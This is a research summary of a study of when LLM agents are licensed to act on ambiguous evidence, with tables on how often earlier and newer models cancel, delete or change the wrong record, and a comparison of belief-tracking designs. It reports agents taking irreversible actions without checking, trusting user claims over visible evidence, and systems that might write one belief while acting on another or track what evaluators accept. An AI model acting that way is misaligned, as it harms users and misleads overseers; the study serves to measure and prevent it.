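*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent's evidence as the set σ of all environment states that could have produced its observations. This is a classical information state, with database states in place of possible worlds. A claim φ, such as "exactly one reservation matches", is also a set of states. The evidence *entails* the claim if σ ⊆ φ and *refutes* it if σ and φ have no state in common. Otherwise the claim is *open*.

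A request usually takes some claims for granted. Zhao and colleagues count an action as licensed if each of these claims meets at least one of three conditions:

- the evidence entails it;
- the agent asked the user about it, and the user settled it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway;
- the agent told the user about the doubt while it was still possible to undo the action.

They tested 36 earlier agents on 16 requests like the one about the flight, along with three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The agents could neither ask the user nor undo the action, so acting was unlicensed whenever two records matched. The rates of unlicensed action depended heavily on what the search returned:

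| Search result when two records match | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| both records | 20% | 0% |
| one record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| one record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| one record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| one record and no warning | 79% | 93–100% |

The last row mainly tests the search tool. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's lookups return the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases, because its choice can depend only on what it has seen.

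The count is more revealing because it refutes the claim that only one record matches. Most of the earlier agents could answer "How many reservations match?" when asked separately, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. They didn't use the count when deciding whether to cancel. The newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. More reasoning had a similar effect on one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b. It opened the second record in under 10 per cent of runs at low effort and over 90 per cent at high effort, where its rate of unlicensed action fell below 5 per cent.

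The user's claims also affected whether agents acted. In another set of tasks, a user might ask an agent to delete a folder and say it was empty, while the search reported one item in it. Among the 27 agents that usually acted when such a claim was true, 28 per cent of runs ended in a deletion or similar action, compared with 67 per cent when the user made no such claim. But in the tasks with two matching records, adding "There is only one" increased unlicensed actions from 65 to 78 per cent among 18 reliable agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims about the record they were about to change, but trusted claims about other records unless they could see those records.

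They also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to an existing test of online shopping assistants. The test's original search tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A search tool that required the customer's street before returning an account prevented this. If the user knew the street, agents completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.0 per cent when only one customer had that name.

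### Storage, questions and checks

The designs differ in where they keep beliefs, who chooses the questions, and what connects answers or actions to beliefs:

| Design | Where the beliefs are | Who chooses the questions | What checks the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| model trained on correct answers | weights and activations | the user | feedback, where developers can judge the answer |
| Scientist AI | weighted theories, which a network approximates | the user, with intermediate questions from the Explainer | a training penalty for inconsistent probabilities |
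| BeliefAct | a written list, plus the language model's own knowledge | the language model | comparison of observations with written expectations |
| Zhao and colleagues' standard | no beliefs required, only the evidence | the request, through the claims it takes for granted | comparison of the action with the evidence |

BeliefAct's beliefs are the easiest to read, but the language model could write one thing and act on another. Removing parts of the list slowed the robot down, so the list does affect its actions on average. A stricter test would change a single probability and check whether the next action changes to match, as researchers do with activations. Scientist AI would use training to connect what the system writes to what it acts on, but it penalizes incoherence, and a system's answers can be coherent while tracking the wrong thing, such as what evaluators would accept.

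If the system chooses the questions, its planner can leave out the one that matters, and a reader of the list would see nothing wrong. But if users choose, they learn only about what they think to ask.

Zhao and colleagues' standard can catch an agent that ignores its evidence, without any theory of what the agent believes. Whoever applies the standard has to know how the tools work and which claims the request depends on. This is feasible for a request to cancel a reservation, where a program could compare the number of matching records with the number the request assumes. It is much harder for open-ended research, where neither the possible states nor the relevant claims are known in advance.
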